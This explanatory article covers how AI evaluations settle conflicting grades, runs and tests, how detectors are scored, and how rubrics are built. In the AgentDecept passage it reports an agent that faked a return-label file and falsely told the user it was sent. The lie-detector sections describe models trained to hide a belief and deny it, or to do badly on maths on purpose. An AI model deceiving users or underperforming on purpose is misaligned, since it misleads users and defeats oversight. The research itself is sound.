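# How AI evaluation protocols should resolve conflicting results and limit subjective grading

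## What kinds of results conflict in an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, most often of what it can do and sometimes of how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, companies evaluate them before buying them, and several governments have set up institutes to evaluate the most capable ones. Readers usually see a single figure or verdict, but the evidence behind it is usually inconsistent. Graders disagree, repeated attempts produce different results, two tests rank the same systems in opposite orders, and sometimes the answer key contains mistakes. An evaluator who wants a verdict needs a way to resolve these conflicts.

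Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a language model can answer customers' questions about their policies, and collects 100 real questions. Each question is an item, and one attempt by the model at one item is a run. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompt and perhaps a search tool for the policy documents. A grader then scores each answer. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for a fixed phrase, or a second language model (a model grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder"). If a question has one right answer, the grader can compare the output with an answer key, the recorded answers that the evaluation treats as correct. If many answers are acceptable, the grader uses a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names the relevant exclusion".

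The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation", from choosing items to scoring outputs. A complete protocol also needs a decision rule, which maps every possible pattern of results to a verdict. "Accept the model if at least 65 of its 100 answers pass" is an incomplete decision rule because it leaves open how to count an answer that one grader passes and another fails.

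### Four kinds of conflict

Results can contradict each other in four ways:

- Grader against grader: two people read the same answer about a burst pipe, and one passes it while the other fails it for leaving out the excess.
- Run against run: the model answers a question correctly on the first attempt and wrongly on the second, with the same prompt and the same settings.
- Test against test: a model beats its rival on a multiple-choice insurance exam and loses to it on customers' own questions.
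- Result against answer key: the model gives the right answer and a program marks it wrong, because the key contains an error.

Repeated runs of the same test can conflict because language models choose their words partly by chance. Setting the randomness to zero does not remove the variation, since, as the International Network notes, the way a provider batches requests also affects the output. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps with tools, and gave each agent five attempts at every task. The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a success rate of 70 per cent may describe an agent that always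 fails the same tasks or one that fails different tasks each time. Changing failures are much harder to plan for than a known set, which a developer can fix or guard against.

The method a protocol uses to combine several runs of one item can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. The probability that it succeeds on a majority of them is 83.7 per cent, and on all five it is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent. All three figures correctly describe the same agent. The at-least-once figure, which researchers call pass@k for k attempts, is useful for measuring what an agent can do with retries. Someone about to let the agent act unsupervised will care more about the all-five figure. The International Network therefore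 tells evaluators to choose the method that fits what they mean to measure, and to document it.

Tests often give conflicting results because they measure different things under the same name. Even a single test can be used to measure two things. NIST, in explaining its document AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on a fixed set of items) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions). If the insurance company's model gets 70 of 100 answers right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 per cent. As an estimate of how the model will do with next year's customers, that figure has a 95 per cent range of roughly 61 to 79, by the usual approximation. If the company requires 65 per cent, the model's benchmark accuracy is high enough, but its generalized accuracy may not be.

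The Princeton researchers also found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that simulates customer service. The errors particularly distorted their measure of whether an agent can predict its own success. An agent that solved a task, and was confident that it had, was scored as overconfident whenever the key was wrong. When the researchers used a verified subset of tasks without the known errors, the prediction scores improved for almost every agent.

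### One hundred answers and four totals

In the insurance company example, the model has given one answer to each of the 100 questions, and the company will accept the model if at least 65 answers pass. Two graders mark every answer with the same rubric. Grader A passes 70 answers and grader B passes 60, including 55 that both pass. So A passes 15 answers that B fails, B passes 5 that A fails, and both fail 25.

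| Rule for passing an answer | Answers passed | Verdict at a pass mark of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders must pass it | 55 | Fail |
| Grader B alone decides | 60 | Fail |
| Grader A alone decides | 70 | Pass |
| Either grader may pass it | 75 | Pass |

Every row uses the same answers and the same grades. The verdict still changes with the rule, even though the two graders agree on 80 of the 100 answers. That level of agreement would look respectable in a published result, although statisticians have better measures of agreement than a raw percentage.

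Only the 20 disputed answers can change the total, so any rule that keeps the agreed grades must produce a total between 55 and 75. The company's pass mark of 65 is exactly in the middle of that range. If the pass mark were 50 or 80, the disagreement would not affect the verdict. For a decision, then, the amount of disagreement matters less than whether the pass mark falls within the range of possible totals. Averaging the two graders' totals, another reasonable rule, gives exactly 65, and the model then passes only because the company wrote "at least 65" and not "more than 65".

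### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Every row of the table is defensible. Requiring both graders to pass an answer makes sense if a wrong answer could lead a customer to lose a claim. Accepting a pass from either makes sense if graders tend to overlook answers that are unusual but valid. There is a reason to follow grader A if A has spent twenty years handling claims, or grader B if B kept closer to the rubric.

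If the company picks one of these rules before anyone grades, it has a test with a known pass mark. The verdict means less if the company picks the rule after seeing the totals, even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a project lead expected the model to pass. Grader B's total of 60 looks odd to her, so she reads through B's marking and finds that B failed several answers for their tone, which the rubric barely mentions. She now has a sound reason to think Grader A's total seems fairer. But if B had returned 70 and A had returned 60, she would have had no occasion to check B's marking, and she might well have found an equally sound objection to A's. She never cites her preference as a reason, but it affects which grades she examines and when she stops looking.

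The either-grader total in the table can never be lower than the other three, and the both-graders total can never be higher. Someone who wants a pass and can choose among the four rules after seeing the totals can therefore get one whenever the most lenient rule gives it. Whatever rule the published result names, the test in effect becomes "either grader may pass it", or "both graders must pass it" if the person choosing wants a failure. A customer who reads "70 out of 100, marked by grader A" cannot tell which of these tests took place.

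Evaluators already know a version of this problem from adjusting prompts. The International Network asks them to settle prompts, settings and other parts of the protocol on one set of items and report results on another. It calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rough starting point, it suggests exploring with a handful of items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent, and leaving 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the end.

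The same method would work for conflicting grades. Graders A and B could argue over 70 of the answers, agree on a rule, and then apply it to the 30 they had not yet seen. The company would get a less precise score, since a result of 70 per cent on 30 answers would be uncertain by about 16 points either way, compared with 9 points on all 100.

The South Korean government is running a contest to develop national AI models that eliminates teams after each round. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, an article for the news site iNews24, reports that the second round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment, and that people inside and outside the project then objected to the criteria. Fixed weights settle every conflict among the three measures, but people can still disagree about what each measure should contain. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan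 University, told Seo that if usability is to count heavily again in the third round, the organisers should give the firms concrete targets beforehand so that they can prepare and accept the outcome. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted usability measured with reproducible figures, such as response delay and serving cost, instead of a vote on impressions.

### Consistent grades and correct grades

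Lee's proposal would certainly reduce disagreement, because any two people with the same equipment should get much the same figure for response delay. But a fast model isn't necessarily a usable one, and it is easy to write a protocol that treats the two as the same. Grades can likewise be consistent, with an answer getting the same grade no matter who marks it or how often, and still be incorrect because the answer deserves a different grade.

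Agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are correct. If the insurance company dismissed grader B, the 20 disputes would disappear, but the company still wouldn't know whether A was right to pass those 15 extra answers. The 55 joint passes aren't necessarily correct either. If both graders misread an exclusion clause in the same way, they will agree about every answer that involves it and be wrong each time. A program that compares outputs with a faulty key is the extreme case, since it repeats the same error every time. Conversely, several graders who make random mistakes on different answers will disagree often, yet their majority may be close to the truth.

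Consistency is much easier to check than correctness, because it takes only a second round of grading. To check correctness, the evaluator needs ground truth, a correct answer established independently of both the system and the grader. Open-ended answers often have no ground truth, so evaluators have to rely on careful human judgement instead. The International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and checking graders for bias. This is sensible, but the comparison can be no more reliable than the human judgements it uses.

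A protocol that pursues only agreement may also test something other than what the evaluator intended. The International Network warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, at the expense of what they wanted to know. The company could avoid grading disputes by replacing its customers' questions with multiple-choice ones, but the test would no longer reflect how its customers write. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, relays a similar caution from NIST's draft that automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time, and less well on subjective ones.

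The Princeton researchers use "consistency" to mean that the system under test behaves the same way from run to run. This also differs from accuracy, since an agent that fails the same 30 tasks every time is entirely consistent. They found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability, a combined measure that includes consistency, improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary, and the findings are based on a small set of benchmarks.

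### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for technical staff, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers only automated benchmarks. Its three parts deal with setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part bears most directly on conflicting results. According to the Princeton researchers, its practices concern statistical uncertainty, sharing evaluation details and data, and suitably qualified claims. NIST has since addressed other kinds of assessment in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which covers assessments that organisations tailor to their own needs, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

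The International Network completed its own document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the AI Security Institute, the network's British member. The document builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its scope excludes interpreting results, evaluating agents and testing safeguards. It suggests using several model graders and calculating how far they agree, but gives no rule for which grade to record when they differ.

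The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an earlier statement of what the network agrees on, says evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they begin and describe each evaluation separately in their reports. Separate reporting keeps a conflict between two tests visible, but the reader then has to decide which test to trust.

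## How does scoring a detector differ from grading what a model writes?

Some evaluations have the ground truth that the insurance company lacked. A university that wants to catch machine-written essays can test a detector, a system that reports whether some property is present, on essays whose origin the university already knows. Each verdict is then right or wrong, regardless of anyone's opinion of the essay. Grading an answer to a customer also attaches a label to a piece of text, but the statistics that describe a detector all depend on knowing the true label.

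### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the university's test set has 10,000 essays, and language models wrote 100 of them. The detector labels each essay as human-written or model-written, so every essay falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and its actual source.

| | Machine-written (100) | Written by a student (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 90 hits | 495 false alarms |
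| Detector doesn't flag it | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of machine-written essays that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of students' essays that it does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent is the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged essays that are machine-written. Of the 585 essays this detector flagged, 90 were machine-written, so its precision is about 15 per cent.

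A detector that catches nine in ten machine-written essays and clears 19 in 20 honest students would therefore make about 85 false accusations in every 100. The honest students outnumber the rest by 99 to one, and 5 per cent of a very large group is more people than 90 per cent of a very small one. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence (the share of all cases that have the property), then:

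precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

If models had written half the essays, the same detector would have a precision of 95 per cent. So precision measured on a test set that is half machine-written doesn't apply to a university where models write 1 per cent of the essays.

Plain accuracy is even less helpful here. The detector classifies 95 per cent of the essays correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify about 99 per cent correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. It is 92.5 per cent for the university's detector and 50 per cent for the one that never flags anything.

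At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity needs a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent or lower for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Text-detection researchers often report sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a new text detector, does so, arguing that wrongly accusing a human writer is unacceptable in academic or forensic settings. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, uses the same rate and mentions the risk of bias against people who write English as a second language.

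### Setting the alarm threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and the evaluator chooses a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more machine-written essays but also falsely accuses more students. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, which *ARB* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a machine-written essay, scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

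*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which examines how lies show up inside language models, uses the area as its main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. This makes the area useful for testing whether there is any signal to find. But as the paper acknowledges, a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false alarms. A large area doesn't guarantee that a detector will work within that limit.

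A detector might score 20 of 1,000 student essays higher than any machine-written essay because they are so formulaic, and score the other 980 lower than every machine-written essay. A random machine-written essay would then outscore a random student's essay 98 per cent of the time, so the area under the ROC curve would be 0.98. If the university allows at most ten false alarms (1 per cent), the threshold has to be above every machine-written essay's score, and the detector catches none of them. If it allows 20, the detector can catch them all. *ARB* warns that a detector can have a respectable area under the curve even when its sensitivity at low false-alarm rates is close to zero.

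The university should set its threshold on essays outside the test set. If it used the test essays, the false-alarm rate would be 1 per cent by construction, and the test wouldn't show what rate to expect next term. With only 200 students' essays, 1 per cent is two essays, so the threshold would depend on the second and third highest scores. Anyone who could move the threshold afterwards could also choose the one that made the detector look best, much as the insurance company could pick its favourite grader. *AEyeDE* sets its thresholds on one portion of the data and keeps them fixed for the test.

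The way the threshold is set can change a detector's reported sensitivity. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented a deception detector for which other researchers had reported a sensitivity of at least 96 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms in 2025. The published method averages the scores of a response's tokens (words or fragments of words) to give the response one score, then sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of honest responses exceed it. The released code instead set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, sensitivity on one test set fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

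### Where the correct answers come from

An evaluator can establish a case's true label by planting the case, knowing where it came from, checking what happened afterwards, or asking experts to agree on the label.

Planting means deliberately creating the cases used to test a detector. Researchers who need machine-written essays can have a model write some, and researchers who need lies can instruct or train a model to lie. They know the label of each case because they created it, provided that the model did what they intended.

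Provenance works when an item's history rules out one of the labels. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of web pages from 2019 to 2026, uses pages from before 2022 as known human text to measure its detectors' false alarms. It also excludes benchmark texts that overlap with a detector's training data, since a detector may do unusually well on texts it has already seen. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) takes the same approach with essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. As is often the case with provenance, those essays give only one of the two error rates. They give a false-alarm rate but no miss rate, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

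Some claims can be checked later against a record. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and compared what each agent told the user with a log of what it had done. One agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed that, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The log contradicts this, and checking the log takes no opinion about the agent. (The agent also got a higher score for completing the task than one that admitted the problem.)

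When there is no planted case, history or record to supply the correct label, several experts label each item, and the evaluator treats their agreed label as the truth. The detector's score then measures how well it matches the experts' labels. Only this source of labels relies on the kind of judgement needed to grade open-ended output.

The other sources still need a definition of AI text, and choosing one takes judgement. If a student writes an essay and has a model tidy the grammar, the university may know exactly how the essay was written and still not know how to label it. *Your AI Text is not Mine* (2026) notes that the label depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect any AI involvement or only a high proportion of it. The definition also affects the error rates. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the false-alarm rate of GPTZero, a commercial detector,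 rose about tenfold when the analysis counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and relaxed the required confidence. But the university can settle its definition once, before the test, and apply it to every essay, whereas someone grading open-ended answers has to keep making new decisions of this kind.

### What a dispute looks like in each task

A detector makes an error when its verdict doesn't match a known label. The error is either a miss or a false alarm, and the university can decide how serious each kind is. A grader's errors are harder to define. If grader B fails an answer about a burst pipe because it leaves out the excess, B is wrong only if the customer didn't need to know about the excess, and two experienced claims handlers could disagree about that.

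Disputes about the detector end when someone looks up who wrote the essay. The insurance company can also look up some facts, such as whether the policy covers burst pipes. But no record shows whether an answer was clear enough for a worried customer. To settle that, the company needs adjudication, a procedure that turns conflicting grades into one recorded outcome.

A second opinion also has a different value in each task. Suppose the university buys another detector with the same 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and the two make errors independently. If the university accuses a student only when both detectors flag the essay, sensitivity falls to 81 per cent, specificity rises to 99.75 per cent, and precision at 1 per cent prevalence rises from 15 to 77 per cent. If it accuses a student when either detector flags the essay, sensitivity rises to 99 per cent and precision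 drops to 9 per cent. Real detectors probably share many of their errors, so the gains would be smaller, but the university can measure those gains on its labelled essays.

The insurance company could choose from the same rules for its two graders, but without labelled answers it couldn't measure which rule produced more correct grades. It could only use the second grader to see how much the result depended on who did the grading.

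### Nine text detectors on edited human writing

Researchers can test a text detector's robustness by disguising machine-written text and counting how much of it the detector misses. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) also makes the same edits to human writing. It sets a threshold for each of nine detectors so that 1 per cent of unedited human documents trigger a false alarm. It then applies eleven kinds of edit to human documents and counts the false alarms again at the same thresholds.

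Most of the edits made little difference to the detectors' false-alarm rates. Swapping in synonyms, changing the spacing or adding misspellings left every detector's rate at 2 per cent or below. After paraphrasing, the rates ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the detector. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets raised the rates of two detectors to about 70 per cent, and inserting invisible zero-width characters raised a different detector's rate to 98 per cent. The most stable detector's rate never went above 3 per cent.

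These results matter to people who aren't trying to fool anyone, such as a student who runs her own draft through a paraphrasing tool. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and 1 per cent of texts are machine-written, only about 4 alarms in 100 would be correct. The threshold therefore has to come from data that is separate from the test and similar to the texts the detector will be used on. The paraphrasing result is the most open to argument, because the paraphrasing tool may itself be a language model. Some universities would then call its output machine-written, and the 20 per cent would include some correct alarms.

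### Four lie detectors on prompted and trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested four detectors of lies by language models. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. One detector is a second language model that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and rates its confidence that the model lied. Two are probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces text. The Apollo probe, which they re-implemented, uses activations from while the model answers. Their new Did-You-Lie probe uses activations from while the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The fourth detector uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in their probabilities.

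The researchers got models to lie in two ways. With each of 31 models, they took trivia questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They also trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. Some of these models treat the user as a woman, choosing feminine verb endings when they translate her sentences into French, but claim not to know her gender when she asks. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

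All four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model under test was more capable. Most of them did far worse on trained-in lies. Median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The Apollo probe still had some ability to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but it did little better than chance at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

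The judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, which the researchers attribute partly to how they selected responses. To be sure that a model held the hidden belief, they kept only responses whose written reasoning showed it, which made detection easier for a judge that reads the reasoning.

### Can anyone label a lie?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) had already argued that evaluations like this lack trustworthy labels. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label a case, an evaluator has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, but the same words can come from very different causes.

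A model may say something false by reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no view about what Alice will think. A model may also be playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from an existing honesty test that casts it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini falsely assured the President that all was well and described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The test would label this reply dishonest. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

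Smith and colleagues also doubt that planted cases can stand in for natural ones. When a model is trained to lie, the training mostly changes its behavior and may leave its beliefs untouched. Labels taken from the chain of thought cover only deception that a model spells out, so a detector validated on them may miss unstated deception. Cases found in ordinary use are at least as hard to label, because they have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a detector built on simple lies would work on strategic ones, because nobody can currently test it.

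In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, another researcher who works on lie detection agreed about the pitfalls but thought the work was still tractable if evaluators set intent aside and look for statements that the model believes to be false. The researcher argued that evaluators can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) use this definition of lying in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, as do Cooney and colleagues. Smith and colleagues had considered the idea and thought it useful but incomplete, since a model can also recite a falsehood by reflex, say it in character, or come to believe it.

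The reply seems right about narrow factual claims. If a model picks feminine endings in French and then denies knowing the user's gender, the endings are evidence of its belief that doesn't depend on its own account. Cooney and colleagues checked for this with questions unlike those in training, and their better base model acted on the hidden belief in 78 per cent of cases. They found only limited evidence of such beliefs in seven families of trained models that earlier researchers had built. Many of those started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself were unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely reported having each of four hidden habits on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions.

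But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators can therefore include only lies that some method already catches, so the test leaves out the hardest ones. The definition also helps less when a lie doesn't concern a checkable fact. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detector contest, notes that the contest's lies were mostly factual claims that a judge could check, and that a judge might not be able to check lies about how to weigh evidence.

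Some experimental evidence supports the worry about planted cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on half of their categories of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC was 0.95 for categories seen in training and 0.70 to 0.75 for new ones, barely better than asking the untrained model whether there had been a lie. A detector that doesn't carry over from one planted kind of lie to another may not carry over to natural lies either.

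### When a grader becomes a detector

Hopkins and colleagues had about 200,000 examples to label. At first they inferred the labels from behaviour, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the cases against a written definition of lying, and about a quarter of the labels changed. GPT-5 was grading here, applying something like a rubric to open-ended text.

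The researchers chose GPT-5 after comparing five candidate models with a human annotator. This comparison in effect scored each candidate as a detector, because every verdict of "lie" either matched the annotator's label or was a false alarm. GPT-5 matched the annotator on all the items about sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), 80 per cent of the factual lies and 60 per cent of the items about games. Most categories had ten items, and 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. GPT-5's scores are also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked it for doing best on these same items. The labels were one person's judgement, so the comparison measures agreement with her.

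A grader's verdicts can also serve as labels for a detector. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge each agent's report three times, sent disagreements to review, and trained probes on the resulting labels. The judge can identify most outright falsehoods by checking the log. For concealment, though, it has to decide whether an omitted fact was material, and a probe that reproduced the judge's mistakes on that question would score better than one that avoided them.

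The insurance company can get more reliable labels by planting the errors itself. It could take 100 answers that name the relevant exclusion, delete the exclusion from 50, shuffle them all, and ask grader A which answers fail on that criterion. If A fails 45 of the 50 damaged answers and 5 of the 50 intact ones, A's sensitivity and specificity for missing exclusions are both 90 per cent, and the company can use those rates to correct A's totals. It can't do the same for tone until its staff agree on what a bad tone is.

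## Does pass-or-fail scoring make grading less subjective?

When graders disagree about marks out of ten, an evaluator may switch to binary scoring, which allows only two values, such as pass and fail. This gives graders fewer ways to differ, but someone still has to decide what a pass requires, and that decision can be as subjective as any mark. Binary scoring works best when graders answer a narrow question, such as whether an answer states the excess. If the question is as broad as "is this a good answer?", two graders who used to differ by one mark may now give opposite grades.

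### Four ways to score one answer

Suppose the insurance company's rubric has four criteria. An answer about a burst pipe should say whether the policy covers the damage, state the excess, name the relevant exclusion and explain how to claim. The model's answer does everything except state the excess.

| Format | Result for this answer | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark on a scale | Perhaps 7 out of 10 | Each grader decides what matters, how much it matters and what a 7 means |
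| Checklist of yes-or-no criteria | Yes, no, yes, yes | Choosing the criteria, and applying them |
| All-or-nothing success | Fail | Choosing which criteria are compulsory, and applying them |
| Partial credit | 75 per cent, with equal weights | Choosing, weighting and applying the criteria, and setting a pass mark |

Graders who give an overall mark make most of these decisions afresh for every answer, whereas with a checklist, whoever writes the rubric makes many of them once, in writing, where other people can inspect them. A bad decision in the rubric affects every answer, however closely the graders agree. All-or-nothing success and partial credit are two ways to combine a checklist's results.

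Weights can change a result even when nobody disputes the individual grades. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) scored language models' predictions of Korean court rulings out of 10. The correct final order earned 5 points, identifying the issues the court considered earned up to 2, and reaching the court's conclusions on them earned up to 3. A model that guesses the order correctly and discusses none of the issues therefore gets 5 points, the same as a model that handles every issue as the court did but gets the order wrong. If the order, issues and conclusions were instead worth 3, 3 and 4 points, the first model would get 3 and the second 7. Lee and colleagues gave the order the most points because predicting it is the main purpose of the task, but a law teacher could reasonably prefer the other weights.

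### Ten criteria at 95 per cent

All-or-nothing scoring becomes harsher as the checklist grows. Suppose a model's answers meet each of ten criteria independently with probability 0.95. The probability that an answer meets all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, while the model's average score under partial credit is 95 per cent. To pass the all-or-nothing test 90 per cent of the time, the model would need a probability of about 0.99 on each criterion.

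Grading errors compound in the same way. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria, and two graders each judge any one criterion correctly 95 per cent of the time, again independently. They agree on 90.5 per cent of the individual criteria (0.95² + 0.05²). But each has only a 60 per cent chance of judging all ten correctly and passing the answer, so they agree on the overall verdict just 52 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. A company that looked only at the verdicts would underestimate how reliably its graders judge individual criteria.

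Real criteria are rarely independent. A model that misreads a policy will probably fail several criteria at once and pass them all when it reads the policy properly, so complete passes are usually more common than multiplying the individual pass rates suggests. Still, adding a criterion to an all-or-nothing test can make it stricter but never easier, whether or not the test's author intended to change its difficulty.

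### Cutting a graded quality in two

An answer either states the excess or doesn't, but clarity comes in degrees, so a pass-or-fail grade for clarity needs a cutoff. An answer just above the cutoff gets the same grade as an excellent one, and an answer just below it gets the same grade as an incomprehensible one.

Because pass-or-fail grades lose detail, the company needs more answers to get the same precision. Suppose clarity follows a bell curve and the company wants to detect a small difference in average clarity between two models. If the pass mark is in the middle of the range, pass-or-fail grades contain about 64 per cent (2/π) of the information in exact measurements, so the company needs roughly 157 answers to match the precision of 100 measured exactly. If nine answers in ten pass, it needs almost 300. The loss is somewhat smaller compared with a coarse five-point scale.

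Graders also disagree most about answers near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and each grader misjudges an answer's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Two graders will then disagree half the time about an answer of quality 60, 27 per cent of the time at 65, 4 per cent of the time at 70, and almost never at 75. The graders are equally careful throughout, but near the pass mark a small error can change the grade.

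One part of *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether assistants that store facts about a user bring up those facts where they don't belong. A human annotator and a model grader both scored 52 responses from 1 (no problem) to 5 (severe), and gave the same score to 28 of them, or 54 per cent. The benchmark counts a score of 3 or more as a failure. When the scores were reduced to pass or fail in this way, the two agreed on 41 responses, or 79 per cent.

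Thirteen of the 24 disagreements disappeared because both scores were on the same side of the cut. In the other 11, one score became a pass and the other a fail. Only 6 of the original pairs of scores had differed by more than one point, so at least 5 of those 11 came from a 2 and a 3.

Raw agreement rose from 54 to 79 per cent, but two graders who guess will also agree much more often when they have only two options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Given how often the annotator and the model grader each called a response a failure, they would agree about 50 per cent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.57. On the original five-point scores, weighted kappa, which treats near misses as less serious, was 0.63. In a second part of the benchmark,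 on sycophancy, raw agreement rose from 54 to 78 per cent after the cut, while kappa went from 0.73 to 0.54. The two versions of kappa aren't strictly comparable, but neither result suggests that the cut made the grader more reliable.

### Splitting expert judgement into small criteria

Two OpenAI benchmarks divide expert judgement into many small decisions to make it easier to apply. HealthBench, one of the two, tests models' replies in 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and physicians wrote the rubrics. A grader decides only whether a reply meets each criterion, not how good it is overall.

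The survey also describes how averages can hide serious failures. Leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their performance drops by a third in the worst case, and their behaviour in emergencies remains unreliable. Under partial credit, a reply can earn points for clear, accurate advice even if it leaves out the instruction to call an ambulance. An evaluator can address this by making a few criteria compulsory and giving partial credit for the rest.

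*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. The team wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with the help of one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication into the paper's main contributions, and divides those into specific requirements that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. Each requirement, of which there are 8,316 across all 20 papers, gets a pass or a fail. The score at each higher level is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to a single replication score.

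Each leaf is scored pass or fail, but people used judgement to build the rubric above the leaves. Each rubric took several weeks to write, and people set every weight by hand according to importance. The rubrics range from 94 nodes for one paper to 2,551 for another, counting both branches and leaves. Starace and colleagues could have counted only matching results, since those are what replication means, but they chose to give partial credit for writing the right code and for running it, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

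The choice of criteria affects the scores considerably. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4 per cent on a cheaper version of the benchmark that keeps only the criteria about written code, while the best agent on the full benchmark averaged 21.0 per cent. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

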